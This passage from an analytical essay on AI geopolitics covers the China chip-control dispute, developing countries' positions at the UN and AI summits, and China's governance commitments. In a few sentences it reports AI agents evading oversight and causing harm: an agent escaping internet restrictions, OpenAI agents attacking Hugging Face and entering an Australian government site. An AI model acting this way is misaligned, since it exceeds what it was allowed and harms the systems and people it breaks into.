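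The chip clauses have some safety value of their own. Having fewer developers near the frontier means an accident can happen in fewer places and any future agreement would need fewer parties. But the same reasoning would support taking chips away from xAI or Meta, which Amodei did not suggest.

Amodei's main reason for the chip clauses is a different danger, that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or very deep repression of their own people. He called this his primary concern in his July post and described the Chinese Communist Party as "clearly the most capable threat", though not the only one. Someone with that fear would see the American lead itself as a safety measure. But this view requires trusting Washington with the technology more than Beijing, and the Brazilian or Indonesian government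 may not trust either.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, how large the lead would have to be, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also sees a contradiction, since there is no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

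### Why one essay contained both

Amodei made both requests together because a country with a lead can slow down without falling behind, and a larger lead lets it slow down for longer. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. If pacing delays their next models by a year and the chip controls delay the Chinese equivalents by eighteen months, the American lead grows to a year although both sides have slowed down. Everyone then has longer to prepare, but China bears the larger delay without having agreed to any of this.

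That arithmetic also explains how Amodei could promise both a slowdown and a wider lead. The two are compatible only if the controls slow China more than caution slows the United States, and experience since 2022 has not settled whether they can.

The slowdown may depend less on the China clauses than Amodei thought. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow the Americans. Followers save effort by distilling released models, copying methods others have already proved, and picking up ideas from blog posts and gossip. If American companies held each new model back for six months of testing, Chinese companies would have roughly six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting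 American companies' computing power would reduce their lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

If these estimates are right, the United States could regulate its own companies without an agreement with China, and the chip clauses would need a separate justification. But the estimates assume that China stays short of chips, so they do not show what would happen if Washington dropped the controls.

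Anthropic had been asking for chip controls before Amodei called for a slowdown. In a May 2026 paper on how to keep America ahead, Anthropic called the controls "incredibly successful" and blamed loopholes and distillation for the strength of Chinese models. In July it urged tighter controls again, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Amodei says he became convinced of the need to slow down only in the months before September, so he had attached Anthropic's existing request about China to a new request about safety.

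This history supports Xiang's and Xiao's suspicion that the chip clauses did not follow from the danger described in the first half of the essay. But it counts against the Global Times' suggestion that Amodei was hiding something, because he had openly argued for an American lead for months and said in the essay how long he wanted it to grow.

Xiang goes too far in complaining that cooperation and restriction contradict each other. Washington and Moscow negotiated arms control while CoCom withheld Western technology from the Soviet Union. But restriction does make cooperation harder. A Chinese official who had read that Amodei hoped to widen the American lead would have good reason to fear that foreign inspectors had come to learn secrets.

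The harder problem is what China would get in exchange for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) restated the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". That rules out easing the controls as part of a deal. India, by contrast, opened its civilian reactors to inspectors once suppliers offered something in return. Beijing may want some safety measures for its own sake, but it has little reason to accept burdensome ones from people who have said they will offer nothing in return.

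### Profits and pauses

American critics shared much of the Chinese suspicion about money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company had been profitable for two straight quarters, was preparing to go public, and was telling investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted in the Global Times report via the BBC, accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and for that reason does not want the companies to regulate themselves, an objection that does not depend on Amodei acting in bad faith.

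Anthropic's commercial interest varies by request. It would benefit directly from action against distillation, which copies its product, and from chip controls, which hold back cheaper rivals. The benefit of letting evaluators into its offices is less obvious, but requiring this might still protect large companies from newcomers, because large companies can comply more easily than small ones.

Both leading American companies had also delayed some of their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that, for two weeks in August, the company paused the training that prepares its latest models for release, and that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After an agent got past internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused most work with its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a model planned for October. Anthropic's *Improving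 our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

These delays are some evidence that the executives believe their own warnings, since a company that was only pretending to be afraid would not need to shelve a product. They are not very strong evidence, because each company acted after its own models had broken into other people's systems, when doing nothing would also have hurt the company. A few weeks is also far short of the year or two that Amodei thinks would help. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice.

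The pauses don't show whether the China clauses are fair. Anthropic gave up almost nothing under those clauses, because it had stopped serving Chinese-owned companies a year earlier.

### Trump's opposite suspicion

Donald Trump attacked the essay on the same day that Guo spoke of fearmongering, calling efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

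Trump objected to the essay's limits on American companies, and the Global Times objected to its limits on Chinese ones. The first would help China and the second would hurt it, so whether China would gain on balance depends on the size of each effect. If ChinaTalk's estimates are about right, the United States would lose only part of its lead, an outcome that would neither greatly benefit China nor do much to secure American hegemony.

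NDTV notes that Trump and Amodei agreed that China should not catch up, but Trump's policy was looser than the one Amodei wanted. The administration had allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips and had declined to sanction Chinese companies accused of distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained that Washington had to be cautious because Beijing could cut off rare earths and because American data centres use many Chinese components. In mid-September, the president was rejecting the slowdown and had not adopted several of the essay's proposals on China. The essay is therefore good evidence of what one influential company wanted from the United States government, but not of what the government intended.

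### The same warning without the China clauses

If suspicion of containment explains the hostile replies, a warning with no special demands on China should get a friendlier reception. Amodei signed one of several such warnings, the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Its single sentence ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority and did not mention any country. Zeng Yi also signed it, as did Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

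Agreeing to one sentence commits a signatory to little. The statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published in October 2025 demanded far more than anything in Amodei's essay. It called for a ban on developing AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It applied to every country alike. Zhang signed it, as did Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The Chinese government appears to have neither endorsed nor attacked the statement.

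Zeng and Huang Tiejun also signed the 2023 pause letter, three years before Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei now says that a pause made little sense in 2023.

These comparisons suggest that the China clauses caused much of the hostility, but the comparisons have weaknesses. The signatories were scientists already worried about AI, whereas those who attacked Amodei were officials, journalists and commentators picked by a newspaper for a critical story. Guo spoke because a reporter asked him to. Amodei also runs a company that competes with Chinese ones, and he wrote less than two weeks before a Trump-Xi summit with AI on the agenda. Beijing might have criticised him that week whatever he had written.

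Xiao Qian is a better test because, in the same month, she called for cooperation on AI safety in *Foreign Policy* and criticised the essay in the Global Times. There, she objected to the restrictions on China, not to the warning. But she was addressing different audiences, and the Global Times chose which of her remarks to print.

American advocates of a slowdown have begun to ask whether their argument needs to involve China. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, from which Amodei took his slogan. In response, *America First* asked whether the United States could slow down alone, given that it was the only country able to produce a frontier model. Beijing could not describe a law that bound only American companies as containment, but such a law would not protect against an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

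Despite the harsh words of September, the two governments agreed before the month ended to set up a hotline for AI incidents. Xiao had recommended this kind of step, and Amodei welcomed it in his November essay. Both countries took on the same commitments, and the agreement did not change the chip controls.

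## Developing states on AI risk at the United Nations and the AI summits

Chinese diplomats often present their complaints about American technology policy as those of the whole developing world, but developing countries have spoken for themselves at the United Nations and at a series of AI summits. They most often complain that others are writing the rules. Hardly any of them say that AI is harmless or that safety warnings are a pretext.

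### Two resolutions without a vote

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries, including China, sponsored it. The Assembly called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, asked governments not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and urged richer countries to help poorer ones gain access to the technology. The resolution covers only civilian uses and contains little about frontier risk.

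China drafted the second resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with American support and more than 140 sponsors. It deals with capacity-building, which means helping countries get the training, equipment and know-how they need to use AI. The Assembly asked for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Chinese diplomats can cite those words against the chip controls, but the resolution does not mention chips or export controls, and American diplomats evidently found it acceptable.

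In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) point out that the American resolution also linked AI governance to sustainable development and to developing countries' lack of capacity. A government could therefore support both resolutions without choosing between safety and access, or between Washington and Beijing. The Assembly did not vote on either, so no government had to put its doubts on record. The Assembly did vote on China's resolutions on peaceful uses, and developing countries split over them.

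### India and the summits

Britain held the first AI summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the closing declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed, as did China and the United States. This is the clearest case of a group of developing countries accepting that the most advanced AI poses such risks, although Britain had chosen the guests and set the agenda.

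In February 2026 India became the first developing country to host one of the global AI summits, the AI Impact Summit. Safety was one of its seven themes, which also included skills, science and wider access to computing power. Prime Minister Narendra Modi compared AI to nuclear energy, which had proved both destructive and useful. He said that some countries and companies treated AI as a strategic asset to develop in secret, whereas India wanted to share it. He did not name the countries or say that their warnings about AI risk were false. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the non-binding closing declaration.

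Five months earlier, India had told the Security Council that it wanted standards that would address risks, build trust, promote innovation and make the benefits of AI accessible to all (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*). Indian guidelines published that November list loss of control among the risks of AI. They also advise against a separate AI law for now and adopt the principle of "innovation over restraint", under which responsible innovation should normally take priority over caution.

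India is also wary of limits on weapons. In December 2023 the General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to begin collecting governments' views on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. India, Belarus, Mali and Russia voted against. India argued that the subject belonged in an existing arms control forum that works by consensus.

Despite its history of being denied technology, India's government has moved closer to the supplier countries instead of loudly accusing them of containment. During the February summit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. It had earlier joined three of the four older supplier groups after complaining about them for decades. India's reluctance to accept limits on AI seems to come from wanting faster growth and freedom of action for its armed forces. Better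 relations with Washington would not remove either reason, so suspicion of the West explains little of India's policy.

### A panel to check the warnings

In August 2025 the General Assembly created an international panel of 40 scientists, who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, describes the effort as an attempt to assess the technology and consider curbs on its use.

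The first full dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly's rules required one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, who were to summarise the discussion without negotiating commitments. Every government could take part without accepting any limits, so attendance is little evidence of what a country would give up.

The panel is more relevant to the containment charge. Few developing countries can test a frontier model, so their governments have to rely on what an American company, an American official or a Chinese critic tells them. Cai and Guan argue that real inclusion means enabling countries to "genuinely evaluate models", which is harder than adding them to a list of signatories. A shared panel that could assess whether the warnings are true is a cheaper, partial substitute. In February 2026 the Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2,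 with developing countries supplying most of the votes in favor and the United States and Paraguay voting against.

In September the panel published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, the brief concluded that the incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control such programs. The panel has no power to demand access to a company's systems. But it answers to the General Assembly and does not sell AI, so its finding is harder to dismiss as self-serving than Dario Amodei's warnings.

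### The Security Council on 23 September

France held the presidency of the Security Council that month and called a meeting on AI and international security. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France justified the subject by arguing that AI makes it easier to obtain dual-use expertise in cyber, biological and chemical fields.

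Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", Arab News reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei proposed agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify what models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also asked for common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Unlike the chip clauses in his essay, these proposals would apply to everyone.

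Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, made a better argument for developing countries than most of their own ministers did. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, because comparable American tools had more restrictions. He told the Council that the greatest risk was unequal access to AI, both between attackers and defenders and between powerful states and the rest. A safeguard that stops a model from helping criminals can also stop it from helping a hospital under cyberattack. A hospital in Kinshasa is less likely than one in Boston to be on a list of trusted users.

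On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June. The incident affected a country that was not competing in frontier AI, which makes it difficult to say the warnings were invented.

The American president, Donald Trump, expressed the clearest disbelief at the United Nations that week. He had called warnings about AI a "hoax", and on 22 September he told the General Assembly that the people behind them had been wrong about climate change too. He also boasted that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and promised to keep that lead. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that talks on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

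Trump's position makes one version of the containment charge harder to sustain, because a government that calls the danger a hoax is not using fear of it as a pretext, at least in that speech. The Commerce Department had cited weapons and cyberattacks to justify its export rules, so other governments could reasonably ask which part of the administration to believe. But Trump's remark about the lead shows that Washington can openly try to keep China behind without mentioning safety.

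### "A new form of gatekeeping"

Pakistan's speech at the Council came closest to China's charge. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that Ishaq Dar, the foreign minister, warned against letting the pacing of frontier AI turn into "a new form of gatekeeping". If a few countries set the pace and used restrictions to hold back the rest, he argued, existing divides would worsen and a safety agenda could become "a strategy of technological exclusion". Dar's reference to pacing the frontier used the slogan of Amodei's essay, published eleven days earlier.

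Dar's "if" made his statement a warning about what pacing might become, and he did not say that anyone had invented the danger. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) carried an agency report that left out the "if", so Dar appeared to predict that the safety agenda would turn into exclusion.

In the same speech, Dar accepted more limits on AI than most ministers did. He wanted people to stay in control of AI at every stage of its design and to limit the speed and nature of its future capabilities. He welcomed the recognition that competition was driving a race that "no one can win safely". Pakistan supported restraint but was suspicious of who would decide on it, and Dar insisted that decisions "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

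Pakistan had made parts of this argument before. In September 2025 its defence minister told the Council that AI must not become a tool of coercion or "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. On another occasion its deputy ambassador, Usman Jadoon, asked for the removal of "all undue restrictions" on developing countries' access to new technology. China's resolutions on peaceful uses, the first of which Pakistan sponsored, also use the phrase "undue restrictions". Pakistan's statements on AI are more directly linked to nonproliferation disputes than those of any other developing country. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, did not get the exemption that the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India in 2008, and still faces American controls on dual-use goods.

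Pakistan's government has accepted the case for limits on AI in one area, nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Ambassador Syed Haider Shah told the Council that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons and that AI must never target nuclear command systems, according to Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). These rules would apply to Pakistan's own arsenal, but Pakistan also has a strategic reason to want them, because they would protect its command systems from Indian attacks that use AI.

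### Belize, Congo and the count of 128

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that September's General Assembly debate, compared with five four years earlier. Even if all 66 statements that left it out came from the Group of 77, about half of the group's 134 members must have mentioned it. The count does not show what they said about it. Khalilur Rahman, the foreign minister of Bangladesh, who chaired the debate, said in his closing summary that many speakers had treated AI as a question of who designs it, who benefits, who bears the risks and who is accountable for harm, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). He was describing other people's speeches, so his summary is better evidence of the general mood than of Bangladesh's policy.

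John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, said that well-governed AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services. He warned that without good governance it could make critical systems vulnerable, put people out of work and tie developing countries to "technologies and rules designed elsewhere". The threat to critical systems is close to frontier risk, since a capable model could attack a small country's power grid or banks. Briceño did not suggest that rich countries had exaggerated this danger.

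The Democratic Republic of the Congo sat on the Security Council that year. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the September session that developing countries should not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or just receive standards they had little part in shaping. She did not want new technology to reproduce the economic imbalances of earlier decades. In the remarks Reuters quoted, she neither endorsed nor disputed the warnings of Bengio and the executives.

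Congo's complaint is partly economic, because its mines produce most of the world's cobalt as well as other minerals used in electronics and batteries. According to allAfrica's *'Peace Remains Only a Promise' for Millions in Eastern DR Congo*, Prime Minister Judith Suminwa told the General Assembly that the country rejected a model in which it only digs up raw materials while research, technology and most of the profits stay elsewhere. She was speaking about both clean energy and AI infrastructure. Beijing cannot easily make the same complaint, since Chinese companies control many of Congo's largest cobalt mines and refine most of the metal in China.

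### Brazil, Kenya and Mozambique

At the Delhi summit, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that when a few people control the algorithms and digital infrastructure, the result is domination, not innovation. The dangers he listed included autonomous weapons, disinformation, hate speech and insecure work, all of which are already visible. He did not list AI models escaping human control. Lula wanted the United Nations to lead on AI because every country belongs to it, and he thought neither China's proposed AI organisation nor a partnership that began in the Group of Seven could replace it.

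His fear of domination resembles the Chinese argument about hegemony, but he was mainly attacking large technology companies, which he wanted to regulate. In December 2024 the Brazilian senate passed an AI bill that would ban some uses, impose duties on others according to risk, and set extra rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The government's support for the bill suggests that it thought the dangers were real. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Brazil's ambassador said that even the best researchers could not assess the full scale of the challenge, and asked members not to concentrate the discussion in the Council.

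Kenya has engaged with frontier risk more practically than most African states. It signed the Bletchley declaration, and in November 2024 it became the only African member of an American-convened network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and share their methods. Membership gives Kenyan officials some chance to learn how the tests work before they judge the warnings. It is also evidence against the idea that African governments see Western safety work as a trap. However, Kenya is only one of 54 African countries, and it may have joined for the training and contacts.

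Mozambique made the most careful statement of any African government, telling the UN Security Council in July 2023 that if credible evidence emerged that AI threatened human existence, governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor it. The condition was sensible at the time, but it didn't specify who would judge whether the evidence was credible, a job the UN panel has since partly taken on.

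### Three kinds of response

Six of these governments made statements on AI that are specific enough to compare.

| Government | What it said about the danger | Who it thought should decide | Did it call safety a pretext? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belize | AI could expose critical systems and displace workers | Developing countries should not depend on rules from elsewhere | No |
| Brazil | Disinformation, autonomous weapons and insecure work | The United Nations | No |
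| DR Congo | Not addressed in the quoted remarks | Developing countries should help shape standards | No |
| India | Standards should address risks | Governments, through shared standards | No |
| Mozambique | Wanted a treaty if evidence of an existential threat emerged | Governments, by treaty | No |
| Pakistan | People should control AI and limit its speed | UN forums open to every state | It warned that safety could become one |

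None of the six states denied the danger. Five acknowledged risks and wanted governments to deal with them, while Congo took no position on the risks but asked for a say in making the rules. Only Pakistan raised the possibility of a pretext, and only conditionally.

Six governments are a small sample of the developing countries that mentioned AI. But reporters tend to quote the harshest remarks, so they would probably have reported an open accusation against Washington. Ministers may also have been polite because their countries depend on American aid, markets or chips.

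Belize and Congo give up little by accepting that AI is dangerous, because they do not build frontier models and would not have to close a laboratory if such models were capped. Their support for safety appears sincere, but it does not show what they would do if a limit applied to them, such as inspections of their own data centres. India has more to lose and is the most reluctant of the six.

A slowdown would also hurt countries without AI laboratories if it delayed useful products. The International Monetary Fund estimated in July 2026 that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4 percent over ten years under the right circumstances. If the gain arrived evenly, a one-year delay would leave output in any given year about 0.4 percent lower than without the delay. The World Bank was far more optimistic in August, writing that AI could give developing countries a century's development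 in a decade if they moved quickly on power, connectivity and skills. If so, a one-year delay would mean a large loss. But those conditions are mostly about electricity and education, which governments could keep improving during a pause in AI development in California.

### What independent writers call it

Writers outside government use harsher words. In her 2020 article "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa", the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued that Western technology companies were seeking power over African societies through their products, as colonial governments had once done by force. Her examples included facial recognition and automated credit scoring. She objected to technology arriving in Africa on foreign terms, not to its being kept out, so her article does not support the claim that safety warnings are a means of containment.

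Others dispute the warnings themselves. Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who works in the United States, and three colleagues responded to the 2023 pause letter by saying that talk of an AI apocalypse distracted people from present harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the theft of data. They came much closer to disbelieving in frontier risk than any of the six governments. But they blamed companies and wanted stricter regulation of them, which is far from Beijing's position.

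Journalists can also make a diplomat's complaint sound stronger than it was. Jadoon spoke of undue restrictions, but the Arab News article that quoted him described "geopolitical gatekeeping" and connected it to American export controls on Pakistan. A reader could easily attribute the article's argument to Jadoon.

The word "apartheid" came into this debate from India's nuclear dispute, where Jaswant Singh used it while he was a senior adviser to the prime minister. None of the six governments used that word or "colonialism" in the remarks on AI quoted here. The closest are Wagner's reference to the imbalances of earlier decades and Suminwa's to "past dependencies", but both were describing economic relations rather than a plot to exaggerate danger.

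### A Chinese report on a divided South

Cai and Guan published their Fudan report in July 2026 for the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They argue that developing countries differ too much in their abilities, needs and dependence on foreign technology to form a third pole in AI politics soon. They expect looser cooperation on specific issues, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages.

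They sort countries by what they are able to do and what they want from AI governance, and find four types:

- Most members of the African Union put development first.
- The Association of Southeast Asian Nations tries to balance outside rules against one another.
- India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are strong enough to seek rules and technology of their own.
- Pacific and Caribbean states depend largely on templates from regional and international bodies.

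The gaps in ability are large. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in Africa, less than 6 percent of the American total. The classification is better at explaining what governments can do than at explaining what they say. Belize belongs to the fourth type and Congo presumably to the first, yet Briceño and Wagner made almost the same complaint about technologies designed elsewhere. A richer country such as Brazil can follow the complaint with a law and its own research, while Belize mostly has to rely on persuading others.

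The report's wording reflects its origin. Cai and Guan write that the United States shapes governance through its companies, cloud services, chip controls and testing standards, while China offers "an alternative cooperative narrative". They also say that inclusive governance depends on providing capability, not on "seats at the table". That argument suits Beijing, which offers training and open-weight models. Wagner and Dar asked for seats as well as capability.

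Cai and Guan are scholars at a leading Chinese university, but their main finding goes against Beijing's interest and so deserves some trust. Chinese diplomats benefit from the idea of a united developing world that shares China's grievances, and Cai and Guan say that no such unity exists. They treat China, like the United States and the European Union, as a power whose rules developing countries must cope with. They also recommend that cooperation agreements include clauses to prevent dependence on a foreign supplier. A ministry that followed this advice would need to demand such clauses from Huawei as well as from Microsoft.

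### How far China speaks for them

China and most developing countries share several goals. At the September session, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council to give development and security equal importance and called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Briceño and Wagner hold similar views. All three governments are closer to France, which wants common rules under the United Nations, than to the United States, which opposes a global regulatory body.

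Russia's deputy ambassador instead wanted each state to decide for itself how people should control AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Leaving this to each state would protect sovereignty but do little for a country like Belize, because a model built anywhere could attack its systems.

China and these governments differ over whom to blame. Chinese foreign ministry spokespeople name the United States and describe a deliberate policy. Briceño and Wagner spoke only of "elsewhere", which could include China as well as the United States. Pakistan is the closest of the six to China and is a founding member of China's new AI organisation, but even Dar did not blame the United States by name in his reported remarks.

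China can fairly claim wide support when it asks for training, equipment and a larger role for the United Nations, as the 2024 resolution showed. It has much less support among these governments for the claim that Western warnings about AI are a pretext for containment. Dar's objection to decisions made in a handful of capitals also applies to Beijing. Xi Jinping discussed AI with Trump at the White House the day after Dar raised that objection, and no developing country's leader took part in the talks.

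## What China has accepted and refused since 2023

Chinese diplomats can ask the Security Council for better regulation without giving anything up. The proposals China has agreed to and turned down are a better test of whether suspicion makes it less willing to accept limits on AI.

The least demanding commitments are statements, such as a signed declaration that AI is dangerous. An exchange of information demands more, because a government has to tell others something they did not know. A self-imposed limit is a government's promise to forgo some action, but outsiders cannot confirm that it has kept the promise. Under a checked limit, they can, as inspectors do at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

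### Equal rights and catastrophic harm

On 17 October 2023 the United States tightened its chip controls. The next day Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing. Chinese officials must have drafted the initiative earlier, but it contained a response to the controls.

In the text, China's foreign ministry accepted the case for caution. It wanted people to keep control of AI, proposed testing systems according to their risk, and supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. It also said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. Without naming the United States, it opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and supply-chain barriers resulting from "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

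Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, told the Bletchley summit in Britain that countries have equal rights to develop and use AI regardless of their size. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, although the text contained no complaint about monopolies or chips. This suggests that resentment of the chip controls had not made Beijing unwilling to discuss frontier risk with the United States, though the declaration did not limit what any signatory could do.

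On the summit's second day, ten countries and the European Union agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. Britain had limited that session to a small group of like-minded governments, so China's absence was not a refusal. The network of AI safety institutes that the United States convened in November 2024 also did not include China.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign its statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union said they would work towards defining thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. The Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, did sign a separate set of company promises there, including one not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a declaration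 that contained little about frontier risk, while the United States and Britain refused to sign.

### Who controls the weapons

China's record on military AI is more mixed. In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, it joined the United States and about 60 other countries in a short "call to action" on responsible military use. It did not join the more detailed declaration that the United States launched at the same event. Governments that endorse that declaration are expected to review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but it does not require them to let anyone verify their compliance.

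The follow-up conference in Seoul in September 2024 produced a "blueprint for action", which about 60 countries endorsed. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. The blueprint included a provision on human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already said so in 2022, and American officials had been urging China to do the same.

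The Lima understanding is narrower than the blueprint. Under the Lima wording, an AI program that analyses radar data and reports an incoming attack could operate with little supervision, because it only "informs" a decision that a president makes. Still, Xi accepted a limit on China's forces in a joint understanding with an American president, two years into the chip controls. It probably helped that the limit applied to both countries and that neither wanted to hand the decision to a machine.

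At a third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing document. China and the United States both declined.

China has taken a similar course on autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper it proposed banning "unacceptable" ones, which it described as lethal, operating without any human involvement, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, and one that can be switched off would seem to fall outside the ban. China abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on resolutions about autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

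In November 2026, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, issued a joint statement supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The statement did not require China to accept any particular rule for its forces. It also promised close dialogue on export controls. The Netherlands, which had hosted the conference in The Hague, is home to ASML, the maker of the machines China most needs for advanced chips.

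### Rules at home

China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. MIRI dates the association's founding to June 2025, but its members had already introduced it at an event during the Paris summit that February. Its leaders include Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, who have all warned of catastrophe. The association is a network of existing universities and laboratories that mainly represents China in discussions abroad. It cannot order a company to hand over a model for testing, although the American institute has also relied on companies' consent.

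Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI plan. China proposed to share information about threats, develop tests, and sort AI systems by risk. Most of the Chinese plan's thirteen points are about access, including computing infrastructure, open-source software, data and training for developing countries. Li said AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

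China gives its developers technical advice through the AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued by a national standards committee in September 2024 and now at version 3.0. The first version covered frontier risk as well as political content. The second, issued in September 2025, paid more attention to loss of control and to the misuse of models for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 that covered testing before release.

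China sets binding rules for its AI companies and checks that they comply, but the rules do little to address the dangers in the Bletchley Declaration. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their models. Assessors look mainly at what a chatbot says, including anything that could undermine the political system. A developer that keeps a powerful model for internal research is exempt.

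### Xi in Shanghai

Xi spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the passages that MIRI quotes, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for measures to prevent loss of control. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes other passages, in which Xi warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

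Xi's speech combined the same two concerns as the 2023 initiative, so a reader of either selection alone would misjudge it. But Xi has more authority than any ministry, and his remarks make it safer for Chinese officials and scientists to work on loss of control, although they do not prohibit companies from building any particular model.

His government's main institutional proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li had suggested a year earlier and which is to be based in Shanghai. By late 2026 its founding members included Pakistan. China has promoted it as a place to share technology, train people and coordinate rules. Members do not have to open their laboratories, and China, as host, would gain influence over any standards the organization produced.

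### Two names for one channel

American and Chinese officials held only one meeting on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had taken a stern position on American "restrictions and suppression". That July China suspended separate talks on arms control and nonproliferation, but gave American arms sales to Taiwan as the reason.

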